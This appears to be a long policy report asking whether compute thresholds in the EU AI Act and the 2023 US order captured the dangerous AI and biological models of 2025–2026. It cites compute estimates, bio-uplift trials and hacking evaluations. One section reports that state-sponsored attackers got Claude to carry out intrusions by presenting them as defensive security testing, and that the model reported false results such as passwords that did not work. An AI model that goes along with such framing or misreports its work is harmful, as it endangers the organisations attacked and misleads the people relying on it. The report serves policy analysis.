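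Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise the problem. It competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that distillation explains a significant part of the companies' progress and strengthens the case for those restrictions. Its claims are still detailed enough to be plausible, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how many the companies trained on or how much their models improved. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of samples it used to train the smaller models distilled from R1.

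### Why the thresholds can't see the teacher

Even if every claim is true, the exchanges would have added little to the accused companies' compute totals. If each exchange was as long as an average R1 sample, all 16 million would contain about 86 billion tokens. Training a model with as many active parameters as V3 once on those tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the EU threshold. The developer would also have to count the compute that Claude used to write the answers. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size, but even a model with a trillion active parameters would have used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the threshold.

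The rest of the capability comes from Claude's own training, and the compute for that is counted only in Anthropic's total. Officials who examined the student's records would find a modest training run and a collection of text. A company that rented out the chips would see even less, because it can measure how long they ran but not where the text came from. The student's developer usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train the teacher, and a developer that had broken the teacher's terms of service would have reason not to mention the distillation. Anthropic could see the requests, but it had to infer what the companies wanted them for.

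The teacher's safeguards may not carry over either. A developer whose model is above the EU threshold has to assess what the model can do and reduce its risks, but these duties don't extend to a student that someone else trains on the model's answers. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections that American companies add. A student can learn much of a teacher's skill at mathematics or programming without seeing the examples that trained the teacher to refuse dangerous requests.

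The Commission could designate such a student model based on its capabilities, as it could any other model below the threshold. But it would first have to notice the model, and a low compute total would give it no reason to look.

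## Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5: the 2025 models on either side of the US line

In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. President Trump had revoked the US order that set this threshold about four weeks earlier. Over the next six months Anthropic and OpenAI each said for the first time that they could not rule out one of their models significantly helping novices make biological weapons, and both added stronger safeguards. If 10^26 FLOP was a good threshold, the models that raised this concern should have taken more than that to train.

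### How much compute the largest models took

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | significant uncertainty |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | low precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | speculative |
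| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure, but less than GPT-4.5 | "very likely" |

Grok 3's figure is the firmest. Epoch AI based it on the length of the training run, the hardware xAI had, and statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk. Even if the estimate were four times too high, Grok 3 would still be above the US threshold.

Epoch AI describes Grok 4's training run as the largest known. It estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million, though it warns that xAI's public statements were often vague. At half their rated speed, the chips would have performed about 4.4 × 10^26 operations, close to the figure in the table. Grok 4 would have fallen below the US threshold only if the chips had averaged less than 12% of their rated speed.

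The figures for the two Grok models are not quite consistent. xAI's launch chart suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pre-training. If pre-training alone used as much compute as Grok 3, the total would be over 9 × 10^26 operations, more than 246 million chip-hours could supply even at full rated speed. The chart may have shown chip time instead of compute, as chips perform fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Both models are above the US threshold either way.

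GPT-4.5 is much harder to place. The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 comes from its benchmark scores, a method whose typical error is a factor of 2.2, so the true figure could easily be 1.4 × 10^26. For a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI looked at the hardware instead, because it had better evidence about that than about the number of operations. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days. It did not convert these numbers into FLOP, but anyone can do so by assuming, as the European Commission's worked example does, that the chips ran at half their rated speed:

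low: 40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

high: 100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Even the low figure is above the US threshold. With the smallest cluster and the shortest run, training would have stayed below 10^26 only if the chips averaged less than a third of their rated speed. To match the benchmark estimate, they would have had to average only about a fifth. The hardware figures therefore suggest that GPT-4.5's training compute was above the US threshold, and perhaps as high as Grok 4's.

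A plausible reason for the disagreement is that the benchmark method assumes a model scores about as well as its compute would predict, so it underestimates the compute of a model that performs worse than expected. GPT-4.5 seems to have been such a model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a common nickname for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

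Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run began in May 2024 and ended that September, while the American order was still in force. If the hardware figures are right, OpenAI had to report the run to the Commerce Department. Those reports were not public, so outsiders can't use them to settle the question.

Anthropic has published even less about its models' size. Epoch AI reasoned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it and that Opus 4, as the larger model, took more compute than Sonnet 4. It thought Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, possibly comparable to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The US threshold, 10^26, is twice the bottom of that range and half the top. The best single estimate, 1.5 × 10^26, is above the threshold, but the evidence makes it only slightly more likely than not that Opus 4 crossed it.

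### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, ten times the US threshold, to continue the hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI instead reduced training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times more compute on pre-training than on all later training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning then made the later stages much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that it let developers cut pre-training compute by about a factor of ten and get the same performance. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million. The estimate of a tenfold cut is based on limited data and varies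 with the benchmark.

The new training let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, and applying it to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced a better model still. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't do this because it was short of time. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experiments and carefully built practice problems, and both take longer with a larger model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI probably took a smaller model and gave it as much later training as it could manage by August 2025. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

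The estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, because its spending on research and training compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI does not seem to have revised this conclusion since, but it expected the episode to be temporary. It cited an estimate that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, which would soon raise the total. It therefore predicted that the next flagship model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

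Whether GPT-5 was above the US threshold depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 took. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 was certainly below the threshold. If GPT-4.5 took several times 10^26, GPT-5 could have taken less and still been above it. GPT-5 is easier to place against the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A full tenfold reduction from the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 would put GPT-5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^24, but this is unlikely if OpenAI pushed the later training as far as it could. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's weaker GPT-4.1 took more than 10^25 FLOP.

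### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had never used before. These protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's policy requires the protections if a model reaches that level of capability, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

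Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections it had applied, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of applying them as "a precautionary and provisional action".

In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

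| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out ASL-3. The groups were small, and with a control score of 25%, the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70% instead of 63%.

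No model could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much. By this measure, the trial could fail to clear a model but could not have shown that it was dangerous. The plans in every group also contained critical failures, mistakes serious enough to stop a plan from working.

Other tests gave a mixed picture:

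| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, over five attempts | concern above 80%, ruled out below 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, over five attempts | same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | more than 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that works and also evades suppliers' screening | both at once | failed | failed |

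Opus 4 crossed the level of concern on one of these. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than two older Claude models, which had both scored 18, though Anthropic considers the human grading of that test unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

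Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower safety level. Anthropic gave the planning group an earlier and probably weaker version of it, so the gap between the two models may be somewhat smaller than the ratios suggest. Sonnet 4 also performed clearly below Opus 4 in Deloitte's separate questioning.

These results are cause for concern, but they are far from proof. Anthropic calls written planning exercises much weaker than a real-world test because they don't test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence.

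### OpenAI's "high" classifications and a laboratory trial

OpenAI reached a similar judgement in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent as high for biology. It gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification in August. Both classifications were precautions. OpenAI defines the high level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it said it had no definitive evidence that either model could do this.

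ChatGPT agent was probably below the US threshold. It belongs to the same family as o3, and Epoch AI assumed in its spending estimate that OpenAI's early reasoning models, including the o3 preview, added between 1% and 30% to the compute of GPT-4o or its smaller version. Its high estimate for GPT-4o is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the o3 preview would come to 6.5 × 10^25 at most. Epoch AI also says that o3 took less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, or under about 6.3 × 10^25. ChatGPT agent would have needed over 50% more compute than either limit to cross the US threshold.

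The best evidence on whether models of this generation help novices comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

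Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if AI had doubled the number who finished, from about five people to ten, the difference could still be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

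The trial makes a large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models and complete novices. It does not show that the classifications were mistaken, because Anthropic's threshold also covers people with science degrees and because even a small increase in a very small chance of a pandemic could matter. But the claim that the US threshold missed dangerous models in 2025 rests mainly on two companies' caution about biology, and the only laboratory experiment gives that caution little support.

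### What xAI published about Grok

Grok 3 and Grok 4, the two models most clearly above the US threshold, have no dangerous-capability classification. xAI released Grok 3, and then Grok 4 in July 2025, without a report on tests for dangerous capabilities. In August it published a short model card for Grok 4 with scores on biology, chemistry and hacking tests. Grok 4 beat human experts on a virology test, as Claude had. The card gave no overall danger level, because the limit in xAI's risk policy mainly concerned how often a model answers forbidden requests rather than what it can do.

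xAI also had no published experiment like Anthropic's planning trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers from July 2025, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by anyone else. This one gap doesn't set xAI apart, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no entry either. Meta has none, although it had reported such a trial for Llama 3.1 405B, so the comparison probably covers only each company's newer models.

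General capability gives a rough idea of what a fuller assessment might have found. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scores 147, the same as OpenAI's o3-pro, released on 10 June 2025. A month after o3-pro's release, OpenAI classified another member of the o3 family as high for biology. Grok 4 has similar general ability, so it would be surprising if it were far behind the OpenAI models in biology. The missing classification therefore reflects xAI's procedures more than Grok 4's abilities.

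A compute threshold ought to be most useful in this situation. Anthropic and OpenAI published their test results voluntarily. If the American order had survived, the amount of compute used to train both Grok models would have required xAI to give the government their red-team results, regardless of what it told the public.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers ran Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and got it to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, such as searching for vulnerabilities, writing attack code and sorting stolen data, while people made a few key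 decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded. Some of the results Claude reported were false, including passwords that didn't work.

The campaign is the clearest real-world incident of 2025 involving any of these models. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the model, and security researchers complained that the company released too few technical details for anyone to check its account. But Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that criminals or spies had misused its product on this scale, apart from a reputation for openness and a reason for customers to buy AI to defend against AI attacks.

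Anthropic did not say which version of Claude the attackers used. It detected the campaign in mid-September, before it released Sonnet 4.5, so the likely candidates are Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, a modest update to Opus 4. Sonnet 4's training compute is estimated at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the US threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the Opus models exceeded that threshold. The EU threshold captured all three models.

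The incident also happened in an area where Anthropic had not classified any of its models as dangerous. The ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic said they were not meant to address anything else. So the developer's classification, which is supposed to be a better guide to danger than compute, missed the kind of danger involved and, if the attackers used Sonnet 4, the model as well.

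### Which models each threshold captured

| Model | Sign of danger | EU threshold, 10^25 | US threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | none published | captured | captured |
| Grok 4 | none published | captured | captured |
| GPT-4.5 | none known | captured | undecidable, probably captured |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, as a precaution | captured | undecidable |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | only if the attackers used it | captured | probably below, so missed if they did |
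| ChatGPT agent | high for biology, as a precaution | probably captured | probably missed |
| GPT-5 | high for biology, as a precaution | probably captured | undecidable, missed on the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 |

The EU threshold probably captured all seven models in the table. The law had less effect than the table might lead readers to think, because six of them were released early enough to get a grace period until August 2027. GPT-5 was released five days too late to qualify.

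Whether the US threshold captured the dangerous models depends heavily on compute estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic or OpenAI classified three of these models as possibly dangerous. If Opus 4 was near the top of Epoch AI's range, and GPT-4.5 was large enough that GPT-5 could have exceeded 10^26, the threshold could have captured two of the three. If Opus 4 was near the bottom of that range and the benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, the threshold missed all three.

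Whatever the exact totals, GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5, yet of the two, OpenAI classified only GPT-5 as high for biology. Any threshold low enough to capture GPT-5 would therefore also capture GPT-4.5. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because OpenAI changed how it trained its models between the two.

Anthropic's models fit the premise behind the thresholds better. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, Sonnet 4 at 5.0 × 10^25 and Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. In the planning trial, with the older result regraded to match, their ratios were 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53, so the help they gave rose with their estimated compute. These are only three models, and Epoch AI partly guessed the figures for the two newest from the older ones. But the pattern suggests that compute remains a fair guide within one company's line of models as long as the company trains them in much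 the same way.

Across companies, the largest runs did not produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models took less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these models were below the US threshold. xAI's publications don't show whether the largest runs produced the most dangerous models.

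A lower US threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would probably have captured ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and both Claude 4 models, whichever compute estimates are right. But it would also have captured Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which had shown comparable signs of danger.

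## Biological sequence models and the separate US line at 10^23

The 2023 US order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Language models might help novices carry out known biological attacks, but a model of proteins or DNA is more likely to help an expert design something new. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that some of these tools could make deadlier attacks possible.

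### How the models work

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical base. Biologists write both as strings of letters, so developers can pre-train a model on them much as on text, by having it guess hidden or upcoming letters. Organisms with badly broken genes tend not to survive, so most sequences found in nature work. A model that learns which sequences are typical therefore also learns something about which ones work. Scientists use such models to predict whether a mutation is harmful and to generate new proteins or stretches of DNA.

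Specialised tools do narrower jobs. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Epoch AI found that the largest general models of protein sequences take about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised ones.

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the fear that somebody could use biological tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to get a dangerous sequence past screening. No biological model was anywhere near 10^26, so a threshold there would not have addressed this risk. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written soon after the order, identifies one model above 10^23 and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it. The lower threshold was therefore close to the compute used for the largest biological models, as 10^26 was for language models.

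### Which models were above the line

The model already above the 10^23 line was xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the biotech company BioMap Research and Tsinghua University. *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

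Two later models took more compute to train: ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, and Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) gives estimates for both.

| Model | Trained on | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 times |
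| ESM-2, largest version | proteins | about 9 × 10^22 | 0.9 times |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | about 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 times |
| ESMC 6B | proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 times |
| xTrimoPGLM | proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3, largest version | proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 times |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 times |

The figures for Meta's older ESM-2 and the smaller Evo 2 come from applying the rule of thumb to their published sizes and token counts. The figure for ESMC comes from a model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. For ESM3, the rule gives only 4.5 × 10^23 if the developer, EvolutionaryScale, used its 771 billion tokens once. The company's announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, says the total was over 10^24, so the company presumably went through the data more than twice.

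The smaller Evo 2 is too close to the 10^23 line to say which side it falls on. Brixi and colleagues' estimates leave out the extra computation needed to process very long stretches of DNA, so its true total could be above 10^23. Even the largest Evo 2 used less training compute than DeepSeek-V3 and less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

The order had little time to affect any of the three largest models. Only ESM3 came out while it was in force. BioMap and Tsinghua finished training xTrimoPGLM in June 2023, four months before President Biden signed the order, and the Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked it.

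The word "primarily" also left a gap. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included protein and DNA databases. It probably fell outside the lower threshold because most of its data was text. A much larger language model could train on every known protein and still fall outside it. The around 7 billion known protein sequences would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens if they are as long on average as xTrimoPGLM's. A 10^25 FLOP language model typically trains on around ten trillion tokens, so all those proteins could make up 15% of its data. The order would have treated it as an ordinary language model, well below the 10^26 threshold for such models.

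### The viruses that Evo designed

In 2025 researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. According to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), the work produced 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates. This shows that a sequence model can write a complete, working viral genome, but it doesn't show how reliably the model can do so.

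This is still far from designing a virus that spreads among people. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models had limited ability to predict how an infection causes disease (pathogenesis).

The experiment is also weaker support for the 10^23 threshold than it first seems, because some Evo models are above the threshold and others are below it. If the researchers used Evo 1, or perhaps the smaller Evo 2, the order would not have captured their model.

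### What the developers left out

Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. When they checked whether this had worked, Evo 2 predicted these viruses' genomes poorly, and its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the proteins functioned. When testers tried to make it generate human viral proteins, the results were effectively random.

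EvolutionaryScale took a similar precaution with the small version of ESM3 that it released publicly. It removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

These exclusions may not last once a model is public. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's parameters and code publicly, and they warn that further training for a specific task may get around the model's exclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that general AI systems may also help users restore abilities that a developer deliberately left out.

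Data exclusion is a serious problem for a compute threshold because training on a trillion letters of harmless DNA takes as many operations as training on a trillion letters from dangerous viruses. Evo 2 took more compute than any other model in the table, yet its developers' tests found almost no ability in the area that worries biosecurity experts most. A much smaller model trained on viral data could be more dangerous.

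### Whether more compute makes a biological model more capable

More compute generally helps. xTrimoPGLM beat earlier models on 15 of 18 protein tasks, and Chen and colleagues found that scores tended to rise by a steady amount each time pre-training compute grew by the same factor. But the benefit varied widely by task. Large models were far ahead on hard tasks such as predicting which parts of a protein touch, but only slightly ahead on predicting antibiotic resistance. On 12% of tasks, more training seemed to make the model worse.

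Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, concludes that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. It adds that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. GovAI calls it an open question how well compute predicts the risk of biological tools.

Users can also improve the results after training. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to generate many pieces of DNA, scored them with other models, and kept the best. In this experiment, on how cells control access to their genes, generating more candidates gave better designs. As with language models, the threshold does not count this computation.

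### Were the riskiest tools the largest?

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the most systematic attempt to rate these tools. They found 1,131 tools, picked 57 of the most advanced, and scored each on potential for misuse, maturity and ease of access (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the two higher categories.

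| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: high concern, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Over 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. Several can perform tasks such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

A Red rating is a reason to test a tool more thoroughly, but it is weaker evidence than a test result or a real incident. None of the models in the compute table is known to have any of the three kinds of danger sign used to judge the language models.

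*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed, so the ratings can't be compared with compute tool by tool. The indirect evidence suggests that most of the Red tools were below 10^23, though a list of them could show otherwise. Only a handful of biological models are known to be above that level, and the largest version of ESM3 is not open source. Predicting how a pathogen will mutate is also a narrow task, and specialised tools generally take less compute. Zakaria says that many biological tools need only modest compute and openly available data.

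In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards on fewer than 3% of biological models, and the most capable models tended to have more of them. If that pattern is right, the threshold would mostly have flagged developers who were already being careful. In the 2026 survey, which included large language models, only 2.5% of models had a documented risk assessment before release. A reporting duty would have been least likely to reach the many small tools that nobody had assessed, where it would have been most useful.

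Lowering the threshold would cover more biological models, but most of them are for ordinary work such as designing proteins and drugs. Their known training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and universities make the great majority of the publicly documented ones. At Heim and Koessler's prices, even a 10^23 FLOP run would cost only about $70,000, so a much lower threshold would impose reporting duties on many academic laboratories to find a few risky tools.

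RAND researchers are looking at access to data instead. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), one of them suggests tiered access, so that only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most relevant to misuse. However, restricting public data could slow research.

### Newsom's objection

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

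He gave no example, but biological tools are probably the best one. The risk index partly supports him, since it shows that some of these tools, many of them probably small, have abilities that could help with a biological attack. It doesn't show that they are as dangerous as the leading language models. Candace S.Y. (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, stresses that the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intentions, and on access to laboratory equipment and materials. A tool that predicts mutations is of little use to somebody who can't grow a virus. Zakaria expects that misuse could become easier if general AI systems learn to run the specialised tools for people who lack the training.

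Newsom's objection is strongest against a single threshold for every kind of model. The federal order had partly addressed it a year earlier by setting a separate threshold for biological models. That threshold accounts for biological models generally being smaller than language models, but it doesn't help identify which of them are dangerous. The evidence favours Newsom on that point.

His own suggestions would not have solved the problem either. He wanted the law to consider whether an AI system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The sensitive-data test might have covered some models trained on pathogen data. The other two depend on how somebody uses the system, which is hard to check when anyone can download it and run it in private.

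### The gap in the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate compute threshold for biological models. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to a biological model only if it counts as general-purpose. Evo 2 and ESM3 were trained with enough compute to meet the European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, but they probably don't qualify because they generate DNA and proteins rather than language, images or video.

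Even if both models counted as general-purpose, they are far below 10^25, so the Commission would have to designate them individually before the systemic-risk duties applied. A large language model also trained on every known protein would almost certainly count as general-purpose. The European rules therefore suit such mixed models, which the American order left out, better than the purely biological ones it singled out.

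## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: dangerous models that were probably captured

The riskiest biological tools were probably not the largest, but the leading general-purpose models of 2026 fit the premise behind the compute thresholds better. The strongest signs of danger so far came from the biggest developers' flagship models and concerned hacking, one of the dangers the 2023 American order named.

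### Evidence from hacking tests

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated network attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later tests.

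If attempts are independent, an attacker with a success rate of 3 in 10 has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and one with a rate of 6 in 10 has a 99% chance. These estimates are probably too high for a real network, where one failed attempt might alert the defenders. The result still deserves more weight than a company's own classification.

In July OpenAI released three models: its flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology. In September the company placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the level above High, which no OpenAI model had previously reached. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* explains that this level means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit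 them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with Sol on several hacking tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym: a harder test of the same skill | 30.3% | 42.4% |
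| SRE-Bench: working out a program's logic without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

The scores on recent flaws are the most informative, because Astra's knowledge stops at the end of April 2026 and it is unlikely to have seen those flaws in training. Sol did far worse on them than on the older ones, which suggests that scores on the older flaws partly reflect memory, although the new set may be harder. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke into browsers that their makers had hardened against attack.

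These are mostly OpenAI's own results, and a dramatic classification is also good publicity for a product. But the classification also led OpenAI to slow the release for more safety testing and to restrict the public version, which refuses advanced hacking tasks.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But polls of individuals would miss most attacks on companies, and developers were restricting the most dangerous capabilities during those months.

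OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra improved at hacking as well as programming, so it is probably at least as dangerous as its predecessor. Earlier that month, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding software vulnerabilities (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). In Europe, GPT-6 Cyber would share Astra's classification.

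### How much compute they probably took

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of these models, and no outside estimate seems to be public. Everything in this section is therefore inferred from hardware and earlier models.

Astra is the easiest to place. OpenAI described its training run as the company's largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports. (PC Gamer writes of 100,000 server racks, but it must mean chips, because each rack holds 72 of them.) Such a chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At half that speed, the cluster would perform:

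100,000 chips × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP per day

At that rate, the run would have passed the EU threshold within a day and the US threshold in just over nine days. A 90-day run would have used about 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has not said how long training took, but a 90-day run would have stayed below 10^26 FLOP only if the chips averaged no more than about 5% of their rated speed.

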